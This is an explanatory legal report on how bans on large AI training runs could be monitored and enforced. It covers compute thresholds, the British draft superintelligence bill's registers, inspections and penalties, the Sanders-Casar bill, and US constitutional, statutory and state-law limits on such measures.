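# Legal limits on monitoring and enforcing prohibitions on AI training runs

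## What would enforcing a ban on AI training involve?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train a model by running a very large calculation over data. A ban on training prohibits running that calculation above a certain size or for a certain purpose. To enforce a ban, officials have to find out who is running such calculations, check what companies tell them, stop illegal runs and punish the people responsible. Each of these steps affects somebody's premises, records, property or speech, and constitutions limit how far officials may interfere with them.

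In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would set up such a system. Both would ban "artificial superintelligence", roughly meaning AI that could outmatch humans or overpower their governments. No court has ruled on a ban on training, so most of the relevant law comes from cases about other things, such as hotel registers, junkyards and phone records.

### What there is to find

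A model consists of numbers, its parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data: the computer predicts the next piece of a text, measures its error, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. Compute is the computing work that a run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single sum or multiplication. People also use the word for the chips that do the work. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

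training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of word fragments in the data)

A model with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion word fragments of data therefore takes about 10^25 operations.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American bill would set its threshold at 10^25 operations. A separate Senate bill, S. 2938, sets it ten times higher, at 10^26, according to a summary on Congress Docket. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so only the lower threshold would cover this class of model, which companies have been building for years.

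Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, while nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops identifying the models legislators had in mind.

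Runs of this size are hard to hide. A data-centre chip of the type Nvidia began selling in 2022 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and a training run might get 40% of that. At this rate, 10^25 operations take about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and few companies make them. Each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws a kilowatt or more, so the run needs at least ten megawatts continuously for a month, which the electricity supplier will notice. Many frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the largest scale) rent at least some of their chips from compute providers (companies that own data centres and rent out their capacity), and renting leaves a record in contracts, invoices and usage logs.

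None of these traces proves what the chips were doing. Power readings don't show whether chips are training a model or answering users' queries, and a developer can split a run between several sites. But an official with access to records can work out the size of a run independently from the provider's logs (chips × time × speed) and from the developer's files (parameters and data, with the formula above). A tenfold difference between the two results would need explaining. To make this comparison, the official needs a legal right to see both sets of records.

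### Registers, returns and reports of suspicion

The most detailed public scheme is a British one, the draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* written by the non-profit campaign group ControlAI. The clause numbers below refer to this draft, and the text presented to Parliament may differ. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It sets no compute threshold, so developing such a system would be a crime at any size. Officials would monitor chips to find out who might be doing it.

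Clause 12 of the draft covers detection and applies to compute, defined as capacity to perform operations on chips designed or configured mainly to accelerate AI work. The Home Secretary may designate any person who produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available compute in the UK, starting with those that hold a significant national share, and must publish the list. A designated provider must keep a register of its customers, recording each one's identity, the amount of compute supplied and the purpose, "so far as is known to the provider", and hand it over on request. It must also file regular returns showing its total capacity, the share going to each large customer and any material change since the last return.

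Under a third duty, every provider, designated or not, must report to the Home Secretary when it knows or suspects that a customer is using its compute for an offence under the act. Banks have similar duties to report customers who may be laundering money. Officials may use what they learn only to administer the act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it.

Clause 12 is a looser means of policing training runs than it first appears. The register shows who rented compute, how much, and for what stated purpose, but nobody has to give notice before starting a run or report how many operations it used. The register is also poorly suited to frontier developers that own their chips. Such a developer "controls" compute, so the Home Secretary could designate it and learn its total capacity, but a register of customers would contain little about a company that supplies only itself. To enforce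 a numerical cap, a government would have to add a duty to report the run itself.

People inside the companies may be a better source of information than any register. Within six months of the act's passing, the Home Secretary would have to create anonymous channels for whistle-blowers and a separate scheme for companies that report their own accidents. Whistle-blowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches would have immunity.

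### Inspectors at the door

The people who file reports may not be reliable, so clause 25 allows "challenge inspections" to check the reports, on either of two grounds. The first is that the person or premises is already subject to the draft's monitoring duties, in which case no suspicion is needed. The second is a reasonable suspicion that somebody has committed, is committing or is about to commit one of the main offences.

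An inspector who shows proof of authority may enter any premises at a reasonable time, except those used wholly or mainly as a private home. Once inside, the inspector may examine equipment, systems, data and records, take copies, and demand documents and explanations. The draft does not require a judge to approve the visit, even when it is based on suspicion of a crime that carries life imprisonment. It is doubtful whether human rights law would allow this, and the question needs separate treatment.

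The inspector may also test the model. The company must give access to the system, let the inspector or an outside expert operate it, and provide technical help. The inspector can order the company not to watch or record the test, beyond what that help strictly requires, and not to keep or copy the test's design or detailed results. These restrictions are sensible because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass them. The drawback is that the developer could face a stop order based on a test it never saw, since the Home Secretary may release only high-level conclusions.

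The number of companies that can be inspected without suspicion depends on regulations that have not been written. Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions for people who develop AI systems, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. The draft's definition of an AI system covers anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, so broad regulations under clause 13 could make small firms and university laboratories subject to inspection.

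### Stopping a run

A 29-day training run can finish before an ordinary prosecution begins, so the powers to stop a run have to work faster than a court. The draft has two such powers, and another to preserve evidence.

Under clause 26, the Home Secretary may issue a suspension notice if he or she reasonably believes both that a person has broken the act, is breaking it or is likely to break it, and that continuing the activity creates a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The notice can order the person to stop an activity or to stop using particular systems, equipment or compute.

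Clause 29, which is for emergencies, allows a direction when a dangerous skill in a model has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The skills listed in the draft are carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and other resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. The company need not have broken any rule, so the limits are tighter. The Home Secretary must state the evidence, weigh the effect on lawful business and consider whether a milder measure would be enough. A direction lasts at most six months, and each renewal needs a fresh review and a statement of reasons to Parliament.

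These safeguards do not apply to the everyday power to issue suspension notices. A suspension notice must state its grounds, but it can last for any period it specifies and need not be reported to Parliament. Since a belief that a company is "likely to contravene" the act is enough, a Home Secretary could often avoid the limits on emergency directions by issuing a suspension notice instead. The draft provides no appeal against either.

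Under Clause 27, a preservation notice requires a person to keep specified data, systems or equipment as evidence and not to alter or delete them. If officials stop a training run partway, the evidence includes the partly trained model. Somebody could copy that model or resume training it, so officials may also need to order that it be locked away. Clause 28 requires anyone under inspection, or under a suspension or preservation notice, to give reasonable help.

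### Punishment

The penalties in the draft vary enormously with the offence.

| Conduct | Clauses | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence | 7, 9, 17 | Life imprisonment for individuals; for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Using AI to automate AI research to a substantial extent | 14, 18 | The same |
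| Ignoring the prescribed training precautions | 13, 20 | A fine at a level for regulations to set |
| Giving officials false information, or destroying or hiding records | 19 | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Obstructing an inspector, or disobeying a notice or direction | 30 | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Failing to keep registers or file returns | 12, 21 | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure |

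For a company with a turnover of £50 billion, the 10% fine is £5 billion. If the offence continues, a court may add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, or nearly £7 million a day for this company. On conviction for developing or deploying a superintelligence, the court must also order that the relevant models, data, code, hardware and research records be forfeited and then destroyed, unless investigators need them. The draft makes no exception for hardware owned by someone else, so a cloud company could lose chips because of what a customer did with them.

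The gap between two years for refusing an inspection and life for the main offence gives an executive who knows that an inspection would reveal a banned project a reason, on paper, to refuse it. The main offence covers recklessness as well as intent, and the court presumes a substantial risk where the work has materially improved one of the listed dangerous skills. But prosecutors would still have to show that improvement, and the evidence would probably have come from the inspection that the executive refused.

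The draft also does not criminalise work done wholly outside the UK. If only the chips are abroad and the engineers work in London, liability depends on whether a "substantial part" of the technical or organisational steps took place in the UK. The clause 12 registers cover only compute made available in the UK, so officials might never learn of the run.

### Where the British bill stands

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, presented the bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had released a text by 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It is a private member's bill, meaning a backbencher introduced it rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The government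 does not support this one. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Its position was close to this in November 2025, when the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to the rules that already apply to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

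Sobel has also proposed a smaller step, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes. His amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, supported by more than ten members from several parties, would give the government a last-resort power to order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The government would not need a register of customers to use this power, because the order would apply to a whole data centre. The shutdown would therefore also cut off every other customer using that data centre.

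### The Sanders-Casar bill

The American counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September 2026. They had announced it on 3 September in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The full text and a section-by-section summary are public.

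The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers two kinds of system. The first, as Stan describes the text, beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the first kind more broadly, as a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The wider wording might cover models that companies already sell.

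The bill would ban both superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

The pause would immediately halt work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Under that wording, a president who disliked the department and never staffed it would leave the pause in force indefinitely, which is probably the opposite of what such a president would want.

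A licensing system would follow the pause. Stan reported that companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release. Under the British arrangement, by contrast, a developer may proceed until an official steps in. A licensing authority learns about training runs from companies' applications, so it has difficulty detecting runs by companies that never apply. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would address this by monitoring frontier systems at every stage of their life. The summary doesn't mention an equivalent of the British register of chips and customers.

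Under the bill, the department could inspect powerful models before release and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Individuals, including certain company decision-makers who recklessly break the law, could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets connected with the violation, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

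The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act, called for "a more measured approach" while praising the sponsors. An undated Tom's Guide article published after the bill's introduction reported that it was still in committee.

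### Searches, warrants and levels of scrutiny

If Congress copied the British powers into a statute, people would challenge them under the Constitution, and a few of its basic rules determine where those challenges can start.

The Constitution restricts the government but, with rare exceptions, not private firms. A compute provider that searches its customers' usage logs for its own reasons may break a contract or a privacy statute, but it does not violate anyone's constitutional rights. The Constitution can apply, however, when the government is behind a private company's search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, including tests that the rules authorised but did not require. A law that made cloud companies examine their customers' work for the government would raise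 the same issue.

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". The legal meaning of "search" is narrower than the everyday one. A search occurs when officials intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable (*Katz v. United States*, 1967), or when they physically enter or touch protected property to gain information (*United States v. Jones*, 2012). Walking into a locked server hall is a search, but reading a published register is not. To get a warrant, which is a judge's advance permission for a search, officials must show probable cause. In a criminal case, this means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The warrant must describe that place and the things they are looking for. Administrative searches, which check compliance with regulation, follow less strict rules, and most of what clause 25 allows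 would count as administrative. An inspection on suspicion of a serious offence looks much more like a criminal search.

When a law burdens some other right, courts judge the government's reasons under one of three increasingly strict standards. Rational basis review, the test for ordinary economic regulation, requires only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the government nearly always wins. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to rules that restrict speech without regard to its content, among others, requires an important purpose and a close fit between the purpose and the law. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling purpose and a law narrowly tailored to it, usually the least restrictive one that would work, and most laws fail.

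The legal standard a court applies often decides the case. If a court treated a training cap of 10^25 operations as a limit on the use of industrial machinery, it would require little justification for the number Congress chose. If it treated training as speech, the government would have to defend the number with evidence and explain why a higher cap or a safety test would not be enough.

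## Who in the United States could lawfully impose one?

Congress almost certainly has the power to ban large training runs. The president probably can't order a ban under existing statutes, although several of them let officials demand information or cut off foreigners' access to chips and models. States can act unless Congress has overridden them, but a company could escape many state bans by moving the run elsewhere.

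In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. John Villasenor then argued in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* that no federal or state entity had clear legal authority to issue one. He gave the example of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which exists partly to protect competition, while a moratorium would have competitors stop and restart their work together. His claim is still fair for the agencies, but Congress has a much stronger legal basis for imposing a moratorium.

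### Congress and interstate commerce

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, and the relevant one is the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court reads this power broadly. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), it let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. The Court applied similar reasoning in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) to cannabis that patients grew at home.

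A commercial training run is an easier case than either. The developer buys chips from other states, rents data centres and sells access to the model nationwide. Even a company that trained a model only for its own use would resemble the wheat farmer, because it would be making something it could otherwise buy.

Villasenor noted that the commerce power has limits, but he did not say which one a moratorium would exceed. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not economic activity. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance. A training cap regulates an expensive industrial activity and orders companies to stop doing something, so neither case would give companies much help in challenging it. However, Congress could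 not order state police to enforce the cap (*Printz v. United States*, 1997). It would have to pay for federal inspectors or persuade the states to cooperate.

Congress could also leave some of the details to an agency. Under the nondelegation doctrine it may not give away its power to make law, so it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since the 1930s. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it voted six to three to uphold a scheme in which a federal agency sets the contributions that telephone companies pay towards subsidised service.

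The Sanders-Casar bill would let the new secretary adjust the 10^25 threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That power would probably be lawful if the statute specified what risk the threshold should track, but it would be easier to challenge in court if the secretary could choose any number for any reason.

The political obstacles are larger. The two versions of the bill, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes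 two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. So even if every Democrat supported the bill, an override could need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Congress has less drastic options. Sanders's separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Officials could police this by looking for building sites, but existing data centres could keep training models. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause but published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that the outline includes mandatory risk assessments before training and government power to block unsafe models.

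### The reporting order of 2023

A president who acts without Congress needs authority from the Constitution or an existing statute. President Truman had neither when he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

President Biden therefore cited a statute when he signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop very powerful models. The companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the models' parameters and how these were protected, and hand over safety test results. The initial threshold for reporting was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

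The order also required owners to report computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 of the chips described earlier. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of that size finishes a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have to notify it every quarter of any covered run or cluster, including any planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days.

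Both the order and the proposed rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for keeping the armed forces supplied. One section (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony to administer the act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. A person who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year.

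The government argued that the military would depend on these models, so it needed to know what industry could build and whether the products were secure. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the litigation risks of restricting AI, sets out the objection that the act is meant to secure supplies for defence, while the order was meant to prevent future harm from AI. The objection is weaker against a count of large clusters, which is an ordinary industrial survey, than against a demand for the results of tests for dangerous skills. That demand looks more like safety regulation, which the act does not mention.

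No court settled the question. As Mark and Scher noted, nobody had challenged the order by the time President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The department had not yet finalised its rule. The next section covers the separate issue of constitutional limits on reporting duties.

A future president might not have this statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that Congress had extended the act only to 30 September 2026. § 4555 is not among the act's few permanent sections, so it lapsed on that date unless Congress extended it again. A bill covered in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the act by another five years.

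### Ordering a halt under an old statute

A power to require reports does not let officials stop the activity reported. The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting them do so in 50 U.S.C. § 4511, which allows the president to put defence contracts ahead of others and "allocate" materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. Mark and Scher thought a generous reading might let the president order cloud companies to give priority to customers the government had vetted, or to turn away unvetted ones. They doubted that the power went further, because Congress wrote the law to secure resources, not to restrict access to them.

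That distinction is less clear than they suggest. Under the Commerce Department's allocation rules, an order may forbid the use of particular facilities or divert them to another purpose. But to control the civilian market in a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. A president who wanted the chips for military work might honestly make this finding, but one who only wanted them switched off could not.

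A court would decide for itself what "allocate" means. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency's reading now counts only as far as it persuades the judge, and it is more persuasive if it is thoroughly reasoned and consistent over time. The government would have little consistency to point to if it claimed that a 1950 law had always allowed it to stop AI training.

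The agency would also face the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants when it pushed electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Court held that this wording was too vague to authorise restructuring the energy market. Mark and Scher had "no doubt" that an approval system for AI would raise a major question, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024.

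The closest precedent is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's temporary halt on evictions across much of the country during the pandemic. The agency relied on a 1944 statute that allows measures against the spread of disease and gives fumigation and pest extermination as examples. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to read the statute so broadly. An agency that used the Defense Production Act to halt AI training would be making much the same argument and would probably lose.

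### Emergency powers

A president might instead declare a national emergency and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. He may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

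The U.S. Supreme Court limited the act's scope in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country. The Court held, six to three, that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it.

The government could argue that the tariff ruling doesn't cover a ban on training, because a ban is not a tax and IEEPA contains the word "prohibit". But the majority in that case described the act's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans "engaged in foreign commerce". A president could plausibly use those powers to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips. In January 2024, the Commerce Department relied on the act when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training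 certain large models. The act would be much harder to apply to an American company training a model in Texas on its own chips, unless a court treated a few foreign shareholders as a sufficient foreign interest.

The act also bars the president from restricting the import or export of "informational materials". Judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that training data and model parameters qualify.

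The tariff ruling gave less support to the major questions doctrine than its result suggests. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine, and only they said it has no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argued that the doctrine now appears more tenuous. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, had written in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

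So a government lawyer defending a halt would call it a national security measure and hope to win the votes of the three dissenters and two other justices. Those two votes would be hard to get because both groups in the majority refused to read an enormous power into a general word, and "allocate" is about as general as "regulate".

### Export controls

The government has used export controls more forcefully against AI companies than any other existing power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

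The department used this power against Anthropic in June 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department acted after reports that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released, and use it for cyberattacks. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep every foreign national from using Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort users by citizenship, so it disabled access worldwide. The department let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

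The legal basis for the order is disputable. For years the department had told cloud companies that letting a customer use software on a remote server is a service and does not by itself export the software. Anthropic cooperated and did not sue, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, did.

Even a valid export control is a poor tool for banning training. It can deny chips to a foreign developer, and an interim rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau and colleagues reported. But when Americans train a model in America, nothing is exported. The department could still slow such a run by controlling the training technology, because many researchers at American laboratories are foreign nationals, and those without permanent residence might need a licence to keep working on it.

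Export controls are also attractive because they can be imposed quickly. Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. An ordinary regulator must usually publish a draft and take comments. Mark and Scher counted up to 90 days for White House review of a major draft rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 days for review of the final version. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, long enough for eight of the 29-day runs described earlier, excluding the months an agency spends drafting the rule and answering comments.

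The agency must also justify its choices, or a court can strike down the rule as "arbitrary and capricious". A compute threshold that made sense when officials drafted the rule may be hard to defend a year later if training methods have improved.

The public comment requirement has exceptions for military and foreign affairs functions and for "good cause", which covers some emergencies. A federal appeals court accepted good cause for an aviation security rule issued in 2003 in response to the September 2001 attacks. Mark and Scher nevertheless advised Congress to waive White House review in the statute itself, and noted that Congress could also waive public comment.

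Their main conclusion was that Congress must legislate, because no agency has authority to restrict frontier AI before it reaches the market. This seems right for a general ban on training, but it is too broad for measures against foreign users and customers, as Anthropic learned nine months after publication.

### Voluntary review under pressure

Ten days before the directive to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order that appeared to take the opposite approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary review of models with advanced skills in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises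 mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models.

The order gives no authority for a training ban. But section 3(c) limits only section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore rely on the export statute without contradicting the order.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the arrangement "voluntary in form". HSF Kramer doubted that it was voluntary in practice, because Anthropic had shown officials its model before release and still received the directive. The firm also cited reports that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

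Courts have some experience with consent of this kind. When someone lets officials search without a warrant, courts ask whether the consent was voluntary in all the circumstances (*Schneckloth v. Bustamonte*, 1973). Giving in to a false claim of legal authority doesn't count as voluntary consent. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let police in after they told her they had a warrant. The prosecution later relied on her consent instead of a warrant, and the Court held the consent invalid. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a free speech case, the Court held that officials may try to persuade companies to punish or suppress others' speech but may not coerce them into doing so.

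An official who describes the benefits of a review and accepts a refusal is asking for consent, but one who says that a refusal will lead to export controls is making a threat. Whether a company that then agrees has done so voluntarily depends largely on whether the government could lawfully carry out the threat. If it could, a court may treat the company's choice as difficult but voluntary. The uncertain legal basis of the June directive therefore matters to every developer that later agrees to a nominally voluntary review.

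Few developers will test the point in court. HSF Kramer suggested that negotiation may bring faster and better results than litigation. A government can get a good deal of monitoring through negotiation, at least from companies that value its goodwill.

### What the states require

States can regulate business without a specific grant of power in the federal Constitution. Three state legislatures have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws bans training.

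California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model is a frontier developer and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports.

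Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue figures and adds an annual outside audit, starting in 2028. The bill had passed both chambers by large margins and was awaiting the governor's signature when the law firm Akerman described it. Auditors would have access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if a life was in immediate danger. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits check whether a company follows its own plan, so a developer could pass one while training a model of any size.

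A developer could avoid a state's ban on large training runs within its borders by renting chips in another state, without moving its engineers. The state might respond by banning the sale of any model trained above the limit, wherever the training took place. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a similar California law, which banned the sale of meat from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the affected pigs. The challengers had relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against, or excessively burdening, trade with other states. An AI developer would use the same doctrine, and might argue that a ban on its main product burdens national trade far more than a rule about pens.

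### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law by statute, but an executive order can't do this by itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, required the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law can override conflicting state AI laws by implication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends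 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Informal White House pressure may have done more. A Utah bill with a 10^26 threshold had cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back, but even he thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

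The leading preemption bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state ban on training is none of these, so on a plain reading the bill would not preempt it, although a developer could argue that the ban conflicts with a federal scheme that allows large runs under supervision. On 19 November 2026 one of the sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

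### State rights to compute

Some state legislators want to protect computing instead. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires state and local restrictions on the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. That standard is close to strict scrutiny, so a Montana county that capped training at 10^25 operations would have to justify the number in detail.

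The statute is weaker against the state legislature, which can repeal it or pass a later law that overrides it. The words "lawful purposes" also weaken it, because the state could argue that a training run banned by law no longer has a lawful purpose. A court might reject this argument, since it would leave the act with almost no effect. Montana's statute would give a company no defence against a valid federal ban, because federal law prevails over state law.

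## Can companies be made to report training runs and accept monitoring?

The US government can mostly require companies to report training runs and accept monitoring. American courts have long let the government demand routine business reports, and companies have weaker privacy rights than individuals. A federal law requiring developers and compute providers to report chip use would probably survive a court challenge. Officials would have a harder time obtaining a customer's code and data, or punishing a company for refusing a demand before the company had a chance to seek neutral review.

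### Reports from developers

The basic test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had obtained a court order against salt producers for unfair competition and then told them to report in detail how they were complying. Morton Salt and another producer refused, partly on Fourth Amendment grounds, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them.

Under the *Morton Salt* test, an agency's demand for information is reasonable if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need a warrant or suspicion of wrongdoing. The Court wrote that agencies may check whether companies are obeying the law even if a request reflects "nothing more than official curiosity".

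An agency that Congress had told to enforce a compute threshold could easily meet this test. It would ask each frontier developer for the dates of its training runs, the number of chips and the total operations, which developers already work out to plan their budgets. A developer could more easily resist a demand for every document about AI, because such a demand is indefinite. The weak point of President Biden's 2023 reporting order was the agency's authority to ask for safety test results.

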